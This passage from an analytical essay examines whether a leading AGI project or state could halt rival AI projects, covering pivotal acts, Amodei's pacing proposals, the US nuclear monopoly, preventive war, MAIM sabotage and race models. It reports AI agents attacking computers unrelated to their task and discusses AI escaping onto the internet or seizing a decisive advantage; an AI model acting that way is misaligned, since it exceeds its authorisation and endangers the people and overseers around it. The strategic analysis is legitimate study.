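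Practice wouldn't remove the danger. Developers often train an AI by letting it fail many times, but they couldn't train one this way to destroy the world's chips, because people would notice the first failed attempt. The system would have to apply what it learned in safe conditions to a situation it had never faced. Yudkowsky would accept a pivotal AI that had less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks present methods would almost certainly kill everyone.

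The dilemma is most convincing for a small team that has to do everything through its AI. A reader of the later debate described a trade-off in which the more power an actor has over governments, the less capable its AI needs to be, and vice versa. A government that already controlled much of the chip supply would need less from its AI than a start-up would, perhaps only a system that searched satellite images for hidden data centres or made inspections cheaper.

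Yudkowsky would presumably answer that governments willing to do this could start now. But better inspection or a frightening demonstration of what AI can do might make a state willing to sign an agreement it would otherwise have rejected. So even if no weak system could stop the other projects by purely technical means, one might still change a political decision, though nobody can be sure in advance that it would.

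Timing is also a problem for a strong pivotal act, because the leader would have to build the system, check it and use it before its rivals reached the same point. If the lead were four months, any time spent on safety would come out of those four months.

### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that no single actor can do something so large with a system that is safe because it is weak, but he sees this as a reason for no single actor to try. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) and an earlier post, he argues that intending a pivotal act does harm long before anyone can carry one out.

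A laboratory that planned to shut down all others by force would frighten them, and they might fear for their property and even their lives. They would hurry to build AGI first so that they could shut down their rivals themselves. The laboratory would also have to recruit people willing to break into other companies' systems and cross state borders to destroy their equipment. Its chief executive would have to worry that one of these employees might walk out with a copy of the AI and use it against the company. As the staff grew, they would trust each other less, and if they ever had the power to act, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

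Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody must prevent unsafe projects from continuing, but he denies that the first team to build AGI must do this itself. The team would probably develop other surprising capabilities first, and it could show them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation. Critch also supports developing ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI has escaped onto the internet, provided that AGI developers aren't the ones planning to do it.

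Critch calls his alternative to a pivotal act a pivotal process, in which many institutions each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to disable equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed, built and installed the parts in their own territories. Critch doesn't claim that a pivotal process will succeed, but he thinks it would be safer, because the world would change gradually, and easier, because no institution would keep alarming the others with a plan to change the world alone or have to recruit people willing to carry out such a plan.

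### The replies

Yudkowsky answered that the immune system sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to a country that refused. Another reader thought the devices would in practice be something like missiles, so a false alarm could mean an attack on a foreign country.

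A shared process would still need force, though less than a pivotal act would, because the countries that agreed to it would police themselves. But someone would have to compel any country that didn't agree, and a single determined holdout with enough chips could make the whole effort useless.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubted that demonstrations would persuade governments. He pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Governments hadn't banned it despite seeing alarming results and having plenty of proposals for rules, even though plagues are easier to understand than AI risks and there is far less money in making them. A year later, he conceded that the world had moved slightly closer to stopping AI work than he had expected.

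In the original exchange, Critch objected that Wentworth was judging the act without counting the harm that planning it would do. Wentworth replied that aiming to act alone still made success more likely by several orders of magnitude, even allowing for the hostility Critch described. He gave no calculation for this claim. If acting alone is at least 100 times as likely to work, joint action can have at most a 1 percent chance of success.

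Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, distinguished between a choice that is unlikely to cause a disaster and one that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster. When American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm from bad tests, but he thought the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a careful laboratory that refused to act might do no damage itself but leave a careless one to destroy the world. He welcomed the idea of pivotal processes and objected mainly to the stigma that Critch's argument would attach to pivotal acts. If a pivotal act did turn out to be necessary, he wanted people to have discussed it openly for years rather than rush into it at the last minute.

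Others objected to the term "pivotal act" itself. A comment on *Pivotal acts means something specific* argues that it draws an artificial line between pivotal and ordinary actions and encourages people to look for heroic ones, although people seldom make complex systems safer through heroic changes. This objection matters if many small measures could together do what no single act could. It is less persuasive if only a few months separate the first dangerous system from the next, because small measures take time to add up.

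Critch may well be right that openly planning to disable everyone else's computers makes the race worse, and his critics may also be right that governments will fail to act. The two sides disagree mostly about how likely governments are to cooperate and how much time they have, and neither side gives a worked estimate of the likelihood or the time.

### The lead as a bargaining tool

A leader could also use its advantage to get a better agreement. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies. The coalition would secure its supply chain, build AI quickly and limit its opponents' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, while offering a growing group of countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Eventually, its remaining opponents would be better off accepting the same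 deal than competing with it.

The entente combines chip control, shared benefits and an agreement backed by strength. Each country that joined would leave the others with fewer partners and more reason to join. But the proposal is about which countries win, and it would stop only projects outside the coalition. American companies could keep racing each other, and any of them could still build a dangerous system. To end the acute risk period, the coalition would have to restrain its own projects too.

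By September 2026, Amodei wanted to slow those projects down, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He proposes three steps. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

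Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. He thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to work on alignment. He also thinks a coordinated effort could gain this time without giving up the American lead. Unlike in a pivotal act, the leader would use its lead to be careful while its rivals keep working.

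The United States' lead over China is shorter than the slowdown Amodei wants. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as saying that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. With a lead of six and a half months, the United States could slow down by about half a year. To get a year or two, it would have to lengthen its lead or persuade China to slow down too. Amodei proposes to do both. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his measures to preserve the lead: restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation.

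The rule may be too strict, because China's speed depends partly on America's. Suppose Chinese companies gain six months by learning from American models, and American companies delay their releases by an extra six months. ChinaTalk reasons that the Chinese companies would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes a similar argument for starting with American rules and extending them abroad later. But delayed releases don't slow the work inside American laboratories. Limits on computing power or automated research would, and ChinaTalk expects them to reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

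If the United States slowed down out of caution until China had caught up, it would also have little left to threaten or offer in negotiations. It would have to reach an agreement before it lost its lead, or accept a shorter slowdown to keep some of the lead in reserve.

### Criticism of the plan

Qian objects that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. The people she asked in Washington had no clear answer, and their policies suggested that a larger lead was always better. If so, a government can always put off slowing down until it is further ahead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it needs to lead in, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that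 Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to provide that advantage. Both questions apply even more strongly to the entente, which openly aimed at military superiority.

The New Indian Express bases its argument on a two-player race model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one situation, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to overtake it. According to the newspaper, Amodei's plan assumes this situation and tries to deal with it by restricting chips. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply doesn't increase that fear. On this view, showing China evidence of dangerous AI behaviour would do more to bring about an agreement than tightening the embargo. That follows only if the follower has enough chips to overtake the leader, which the embargo is meant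 to prevent.

Some critics say the plan asks for too much restraint. Leavy (2026) calls it a gift to China in the title of his article, and President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*. The Chinese response was also hostile. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, describing the plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. These objections make the plan a poor start to a negotiation, even if both sides have described it wrongly.

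In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also says that Anthropic hopes its example will make other developers more careful, which he calls a "race to the top", and that its strategy isn't to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set this example, and so encourages others to race too. If Mowshowitz is right, the leader's own effort to stay ahead makes the other projects harder to stop.

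### Could a company do it alone?

A company can slow its own work somewhat, but that doesn't stop the others. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to improve security and run more tests. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that a company that holds back may lose customers, investors and researchers to one that doesn't. OpenAI's safety rules allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

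Only governments can use most of the methods that would stop the other projects. A company can refuse to sell its models, but only a state can ban chip exports. Competing companies that agreed to limit their progress might break antitrust law, so Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks for a waiver. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. A company that sabotaged a foreign laboratory would commit a crime, and the foreign government might blame the company's home country.

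Governments can also interfere with a leading company long before it has a halting advantage. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A company subject to such orders is in no position to decide which other AI projects may continue.

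Unless a company has a very large lead, its best chance of stopping rival projects is to persuade its government to act. It could stop them without the government's help only if its AI became so powerful, so quickly and so secretly that the government couldn't intervene. The company would still have to stop rivals at home and abroad while resisting its own government, or take control of that government first. A company that could do this would have something close to the decisive strategic advantage that Bostrom described.

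## Why did the United States not use its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet bomb?

The United States has come closer than anyone else to holding this kind of power over a rival project. From July 1945 to August 1949 it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them too, and several prominent people urged them to prevent this by force. The government proposed an agreement instead, but the talks failed and the Soviet Union built its own bomb. If the Americans could have stopped the Soviet project and chose not to, a leader in AI might also hold back. If they couldn't have, the episode is better evidence that it is hard to use a lead to stop a rival.

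### Was the advantage decisive?

After Hiroshima, President Truman implied that atomic bombs were rolling off a production line. In fact there was hardly a stockpile at all, according to American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence Strategic bombing*, and once Japan surrendered, the armed forces cared more about going home than about building bombs. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher figures than the US government later released:

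| Year | Bombs, by Gartner's count | Bombs, by the government's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 2 |
| 1946 | 11 | 9 |
| 1947 | 32 | 13 |
| 1948 | 110 | 50 |
| 1949 | 235 | 170 |
| 1950 | 369 | 299 |

Some of the difference may come from counting at different times of year, because production was rising fast. In September 1945, air force planners had asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. By either count, the stockpile didn't reach 123 until 1949, the last year of the monopoly.

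The bombs also needed aircraft and crews. About 30 bombers could carry them in early 1948. By January 1949 more than 120 could, but there were only six teams to assemble the bombs, according to the website Weapons and Warfare. The military normally stored the bombs in pieces, and the website reports that a team needed almost a day to put one together. At that rate, six teams would have taken about 12 days to prepare one bomb for each of 70 cities.

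According to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000), the first plan for these forces, drafted in 1946 and called Pincher, was for bombers to fly from Britain, Egypt and India and destroy Soviet industry while the United States mobilised for a possible invasion. The 1947 plan, Broiler, targeted 24 cities, and its successors in 1948 and 1949 targeted 70, according to *How the West Almost Turned the Cold War Hot*. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that an attack on 70 cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry and kill up to 2.7 million people. The committee did not expect this to defeat the Soviet Union, and thought it might unite the population behind the government.

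An American nuclear attack might not have defeated the Soviet Union. One reader in Grace's reading group pointed out that the country had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The Soviet army could also have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe, and by 1948 American planners hoped only to stop it at the Rhine. The United States therefore did not have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, at least with the forces it had.

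A halting advantage would have required less, because the Americans needed to destroy only the reactors and plants that made material for the Soviet bomb to delay it. They would still have had to find those plants in a closed country and attack again whenever the Soviets rebuilt. A contributor to the forum discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thinks the United States probably could have prevented the Soviet bomb, but admits to limited knowledge of the history. Bostrom writes only that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or "been in a position to achieve" one. An all-out build-up from 1945 might have produced one by 1948, but the government would have had to order it while millions of soldiers were leaving the forces.

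### The Baruch Plan

The Americans first tried to stop rival projects by agreement. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented their plan to the United Nations. An international agency would control uranium and thorium mining and all the dangerous stages of nuclear production, and would inspect every country for secret work. The plan covered power stations as well as bombs because both use the same materials. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that many proposals of the time started from this overlap. The plan would have barred permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect themselves from punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs, but only after the controls were working.

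Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons and, within three months, destroy any they had. Each government would punish violations on its own territory, and talks on international controls would come later. Only the United States had any weapons to destroy, so it would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

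Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its project while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. Stalin could also see that the Americans and their allies would outvote him in any dispute. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

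Better terms might not have saved the talks. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb project in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and may have been unwilling to accept any agreement that left him without a bomb, but the plan's terms made it easy for him to refuse. A leader in AI that offered to share control only after its rivals had stopped would be asking them for the same kind of trust. Bostrom gives a later example of how hard this trust is to win. In 1986 President Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology, but the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him because the Americans wouldn't even share their technology for milking cows.

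### The case for an ultimatum

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons, wanted to use the monopoly to force an agreement. According to Global Governance Forum's *Bertrand Russell*, he argued in a 1948 speech that if Soviet aggression continued, it would be better to fight before the Soviet Union had the bomb, because the West would win sooner and fewer people would die.

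Scholars still dispute what Bertrand Russell proposed. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, argues that he wanted to threaten war to prevent one. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, says he favored a form of preventive war, in which the West should fight unless the Soviets accepted international controls. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, defends the harsher reading that Russell simply called for preventive war. According to The Spectator (1996), Russell told a BBC interviewer in 1959 that he had advocated preventive war and did not repent, though Blitz thinks he misremembered his position.

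Whether an ultimatum would have avoided war depends on how Stalin would have answered it. If he had refused, the West would have had to attack or show that it had been bluffing. He had already rejected inspectors when the Americans offered something in return, and in 1948 he began a blockade of West Berlin that lasted almost a year, although he had no atomic bomb when he began it. These choices suggest that he either doubted the Americans would use their bombs or thought he could survive them. He could also have accepted the ultimatum and continued work on the bomb in secret.

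Others went further than Russell. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a surprise attack. According to Blackwell's review, *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, the political scientist George Quester, in his book on the period, also counts Winston Churchill and several American generals among the advocates of preventive war. In December 1947, a board that had evaluated atomic tests at Bikini advised the government to revise its idea of aggression so that American forces could strike before an enemy did. The heads of the armed forces passed the advice to Truman and marked the relevant paragraphs as a political decision for him to make.

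Some of the most open calls for preventive war came about a year after the Soviet Union got the bomb. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the air force chief removed him.

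### Why Washington refused

The shortage of bombs and the Soviet army in Europe were good military reasons not to attack, but Quester (2000), in *Nuclear monopoly*, puts more weight on morality. He sets out the case for preventive war and asks what deterred the Americans when nobody could retaliate in kind. His answer, in Blackwell's summary, is that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, also puts moral aversion first. It may not be independent support, because its unnamed author worked at the University of Maryland, where Quester taught.

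The Americans objected to starting a war. They can't have objected to killing civilians as such, because they had destroyed two cities in 1945 and were planning to destroy 70 more if war came. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into the 1940s, when the planners thought mainly about how to win. But Truman's rejection of preventive war fits what he did at the time, and Anderson's dismissal suggests that the air force feared the public's reaction to talk of it.

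The diplomat George Kennan had also argued that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler, so a Soviet bomb did not have to mean war. On this view, the United States could contain its rival without destroying it. This reasoning might be less reassuring to an AI leader that feared an accident, since even a cautious rival can build a system it fails to control.

American officials also thought they had more time. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* argues that predictions of when other countries would build a bomb were crucial in shaping policy. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviets to need as long as 20 years, though two of the government's senior scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had said in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviets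 could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953. They tested one on 29 August 1949, almost four years before the most probable date. Shulman (2011) attributes part of their speed to extensive espionage inside the Manhattan Project.

But lack of warning can't be the whole explanation, because the Americans didn't attack after the Soviet test either. In June 1950 they had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them, while Soviet bombers could reach the United States only on one-way missions. This was a better military opportunity than any during the monopoly. For this reason Pimpale, drawing on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, extends the period of American advantage to the mid-1950s. The title of Trachtenberg's history of these years, *A "Wasting Asset"*, refers to the idea that the lead would lose its value if nobody used it. President Eisenhower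 asked in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment, but by early 1955 his official policy ruled out preventive war.

Moral restraint therefore seems to have mattered, most clearly in the early 1950s. In the first years of the monopoly, its effect is hard to separate from that of American weakness. It is also unclear whether a war would have stopped the Soviet bomb for long. Blackwell reports Quester's judgement that war would have been much less than a "once-and-for-all solution". Someone would have had to spend decades occupying or policing the Soviet Union and every other country able to build a bomb.

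### Would an AI hold back?

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect less restraint from an AI than from human leaders. One is that people value each extra gain less than the last. A state won't usually risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of a tenfold expansion. An AI that valued every unit of territory equally would find that gamble as good as keeping what it had, and would prefer the gamble if the chance rose to 11 percent. This argument applies only to an AI with such values. A state that used AI as an adviser would still have leaders who feared losing their cities.

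People also follow rules that don't maximise anything, such as a refusal to strike first. An AI might have no such rules. Its developers could try to give it some, but it would have to follow them even when breaking them offered enormous power. In a state, AI could replace the officers who might refuse an order, leaving only the rules of a few leaders to restrain how the state used its power.

Bostrom also expects a superintelligence to be less confused about what would happen if it acted. The history partly supports him, since the advocates of an early attack would have had a stronger argument if they had correctly forecast the Soviet test and known where the Soviet plants were. But an AI with a better forecast might also see that a war would fail, or that it would stop the rival project only temporarily.

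Conspirators have to worry that a smaller group among them will later seize power from the rest, just as Davidson's bloc of 51 people could split. A single AI would not have this problem, though many copies with different tasks might. Fear of such a betrayal is a weak explanation of American restraint, because Truman led an established government and nothing suggests that he spared the Soviet Union because he feared his own generals would overthrow him.

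Bostrom's remaining reason is the harm an attack would do, and it applies to people as much as to AI. In the 1940s, stopping the Soviet bomb would have meant killing millions. An attack would be far more tempting if a country could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone. Bostrom also imagines a propaganda campaign so effective that other nations would give up their weapons willingly. If Quester is right that Americans recoiled from mass destruction, a bloodless method would remove much of what held them back, but not the objection to ruling other countries without their consent. A leader who expected no deaths could also be wrong, especially if the rival could still launch a nuclear second strike.

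### Where the parallel fails

A stolen bomb design is useless without reactors and plutonium, but a stolen AI model needs only chips. If the leader controlled the chips, halting a rival might therefore take less destruction than stopping the Soviet bomb would have taken in 1949, though a single leaked model could let the rival catch up.

When the United States held the nuclear monopoly, it was also the richest state in the world, with a large navy and air force. The physicists at Los Alamos built the bomb but never controlled it. By contrast, an AI company might build a decisive AI system under the authority of a government that had other plans for it or learned of it late. The choice between restraint and force could then fall to a chief executive with no army, or to officials with only weeks to understand the system.

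Four years was also a long lead. Bostrom estimates that the second superpower trailed the first by 49 months on the atomic bomb, about 36 on the hydrogen bomb, 60 on missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and between one and four on satellites, human spaceflight and long-range missiles. The present gaps in AI, of weeks to months, are closer to those in the space race. The United States could not build enough bombs, negotiate a treaty or settle its own policy in 49 months, and an AI leader would have to do comparable things in a fraction of that time.

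An AI lead might grow, however. The American stockpile increased throughout the monopoly, but the Soviets got steadily closer to a bomb, and one was enough to end the monopoly. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains that a small lead in AI could grow quickly once one side automates its research. Shulman argues that if this sped up research greatly, a lead as long as those between the first nuclear powers would let the leader secure a monopoly with far less expense and loss of life than the United States would have needed to secure its own.

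The leader in AI might also not know when its monopoly had ended. In 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters in the days and weeks after the Soviet test, but some senior officials still refused to believe the result. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an AI breakthrough would probably leave no such trace. A leader that didn't know how close its rivals were might act too early, as the advocates of preventive war wanted, or assume that it still had years, as the CIA did.

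## What would rivals do before the leader got there?

During the nuclear monopoly, the state in the lead was the one that considered attacking first. In a contest over AI, the states behind would have at least as strong a reason to attack. A government that expects a rival's AI project to give the rival power over everyone could try to wreck the project before it succeeds, or speed up its own. It could also accept the leader's promise not to abuse its position, but it would have little reason to believe that promise.

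### The commitment problem

A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could break any promise, because nobody would be strong enough to punish it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The leader may be sincere, but its rivals can't be sure, and its next president or chief executive may feel differently. Rivals therefore have to think about what the leader will be able to do. A rival that attacks now because it expects the leader to be too strong later is making a preventive attack, whereas a pre-emptive attack is meant to stop an enemy who is about to strike.

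Suppose a rival expects to keep 0.45 of everything at stake between itself and the leader if the leader's project fails. If the project succeeds, the rival expects to keep only 0.05. If it attacks now, it expects 0.25, because the attack would be costly but would save it from domination. Where q is the probability that the leader succeeds, the rival's expected share from waiting is:

0.05q + 0.45(1 − q) = 0.45 − 0.40q

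This is less than 0.25, the value of attacking, when q is above 0.5. The rival therefore prefers to attack once it thinks the leader will probably succeed, even if the leader means it no harm. Fear of nuclear retaliation would raise the threshold. If it cut the value of attacking to 0.15, the rival would attack only when q was above 0.75.

Both sides could do better with a deal. If an attack leaves the rival with 0.25 and the leader with 0.45, it destroys 0.30 that they could have shared. The leader could instead promise to give the rival 0.45 after succeeding, and still keep 0.55. But by then the leader would no longer have to keep its promise. If q is 80 percent, the rival will wait only if it thinks there is at least a 37.5 percent chance that the leader will keep its word. Old allies might trust each other that much, but the United States and China might not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum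 count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race and think it most plausible when a state can't credibly promise not to dominate its adversaries.

The rival might also wait and attack later. Suppose q is 60 percent and the rival will learn within a year whether the leader is going to succeed. If an attack would still secure 0.25 at that point, waiting is worth 0.33, so the rival does better by waiting. If by then the leader has protected its data centres so well that an attack would secure only 0.10, waiting is worth 0.24, and the rival does slightly better by attacking at once. A leader that announces strong defences before building them could therefore provoke an early attack.

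### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. According to IAPS's summary, they forecast that great powers will use force to stop any one of them from building superintelligence alone, because the others will fear for their survival. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum summary of the proposal, gives two reasons for this fear. The leading state might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and threaten the survival of the others.

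The sabotage could start with spies or hackers secretly corrupting a training run, so that the leader wasted months on a model that didn't work. If that failed, the rival could attack the data centres with cyberweapons, and after that it could bomb them or the power plants that supply them. A government that expected this would see little point in a bid for dominance. The three men think MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers.

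Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to punish an attacker, whereas MAIM works mainly by making a bid for dominance fail. In the example above, the rival's ability to sabotage the leader's project lowers q, which gives the rival a reason to hold back from open war. This works only while the project stays vulnerable and the rival can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary progress.

The forum summary therefore lists conditions that states would have to maintain. They would have to tell each other in advance which steps would lead to which responses. They would have to build AI data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also have to let each other see enough of what happens inside the data centres to know that nobody is seeking dominance.

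### Could sabotage deter anyone?

Researchers at RAND and MIRI, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, have criticised the proposal, partly because AI progress is hard to observe. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. Suppose one large project in ten is a bid for dominance, and a spy agency recognises 90 percent of such bids but also raises a false alarm over 10 percent of the harmless projects. Half of its alarms would be false. A government might accept those odds for a small act of sabotage but would be unlikely to accept them for a bombing.

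The transparency proposed under MAIM would help with this, but the leader would have to let its rivals inspect the projects it most wants to keep secret. The inspectors could learn how to copy the leader or where best to attack it.

The red lines are vague too. A nuclear test is a distinct event, but an AI project moves towards superintelligence through a series of better models, and each step might look too small to justify an attack. It could help if governments announced limits on something measurable, such as the size of a training run. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so governments would have to revise the limit repeatedly, and each revision could start a new dispute. A limit on how much AI research AI systems may do would address the danger more directly, but it would be much harder for an outsider to check.

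A leader could also spread its computing over many sites or put it underground. If an attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of disabling each of ten sites, it has only a 35 percent chance of disabling all ten. But sabotage doesn't have to be as complete as a first strike on nuclear weapons. If one data centre out of ten survives, the leader has a tenth of its computing power left, and its research might slow drastically. This defence of MAIM is fairly strong before the leader has built the system it wants, but weaker once a dangerous model exists, because a single copy on a surviving site may be all the leader needs.

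Frelinger and Mueller recommend a "rideout" strategy that would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt, which is nearly the opposite of what MAIM requires. The strategy makes any one attack less worthwhile, but if it worked too well, a rival could no longer be sure of being able to stop a bid for dominance next year.

Finally, attacks may escalate. A country whose data centres were bombed would probably strike back, perhaps at more than data centres, and the attacker would have to consider this before carrying out its threat. If the leader thinks its rival won't risk a war, the threat won't deter the leader. Placing data centres in deserts would reduce the deaths from a strike, but the strike would still be an armed attack on the target's territory.

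These objections make it doubtful that MAIM would reliably prevent a bid for dominance. They are much weaker evidence that a frightened state would leave the leader alone, since a government can attack on poor evidence and with little hope of success. Small acts of sabotage are especially tempting. In the earlier example, suppose a covert cyberattack would halve the leader's chance of success at a loss to the rival of only 0.02. The cyberattack would be worthwhile for the rival whenever q was above 10 percent, while an open attack is worthwhile only above 50 percent. A leader should therefore expect interference long before its success seems likely.

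### Washington's options if it fell behind

American strategists have begun to consider such attacks in public. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from August 2026, examines how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI develops. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, advised Joe Biden on national security during his vice-presidency. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes wants the United States to prepare for the possibility that China will reach AGI first. The United States could then sabotage China's systems by sending people to infiltrate the project or by attacking its computers. The last and most dangerous option would be to destroy the data centres with missiles and bombs.

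Stokes thinks a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He reasons, according to Dir.bg's Bulgarian-language *Съветник на Обама*, that governments have come to treat cyberattacks as more or less normal behaviour short of war. This is plausible for spying or brief disruption. It is less certain for an attack that set a country back years on a technology it believed would decide its future, because governments judge an attack by its results as well as its method.

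Bombing a data centre would be technically simple, since ordinary munitions can destroy one. Stokes concedes that it would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed with each other. TechRadar reports that Iranian missiles recently hit Amazon Web Services data centres and disabled some American military systems. That attack shows that data centres are already targets in war, but it is a poor guide to how a nuclear power would respond.

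According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, Stokes said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should study these scenarios, and that Washington should work out what intelligence would justify each measure. Deciding this early makes sense because an official who has only days to judge a surprising report is more likely to misread it. However, detailed plans can also make an attack seem more normal, and a rival that learns of them may prepare its own.

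Dir.bg observes that the report doesn't examine how China would respond to a bombing. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, compared the idea to terrorism and said that China would not let it succeed. It also noted that CNAS has long advised the American government, and warned that extreme ideas from the think tank might become official policy. A newspaper can't commit the Chinese government to anything, but Chinese officials may well read the report the same way.

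China is currently behind. If its leaders accepted Stokes's reasoning, they would be preparing to sabotage data centres in the United States. The outcry over the report is also some evidence against the claim that MAIM already exists. Nuclear powers have spent decades telling each other what they would do if attacked, while a think tank's suggestion that Washington might bomb Chinese data centres was shocking enough to make international news.

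*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest between the two countries as a game. If they play it once, the dominant outcome is that each sabotages the other, because neither can improve its own position by stopping first. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated.

### Racing instead

A state that can't stop the leader, or doesn't dare to, can try to overtake it. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of such a race. In it, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of caution from 0 to 1, and its speed is its skill minus its caution. The fastest team wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals the caution it chose. If the AI is unsafe, everyone gets nothing.

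A team values its own safe victory at 1 and another team's safe victory at 1 minus a number called enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows the others' skill, the leading team can set its caution as high as its lead in skill divided by the enmity, up to a limit of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, for example, it can choose a caution of 0.6. To match its speed, the second team would have to reduce its own caution to 0.3. It would then have a 30 percent chance of a safe victory, which it values at 1, for an expected value of 0.3. Letting the leader win has the same expected value, because it gives the second team a 60 percent chance of a safe outcome that it values at 0.5. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would cut corners to overtake it.

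Solving the model for teams whose skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2 gives these chances of disaster:

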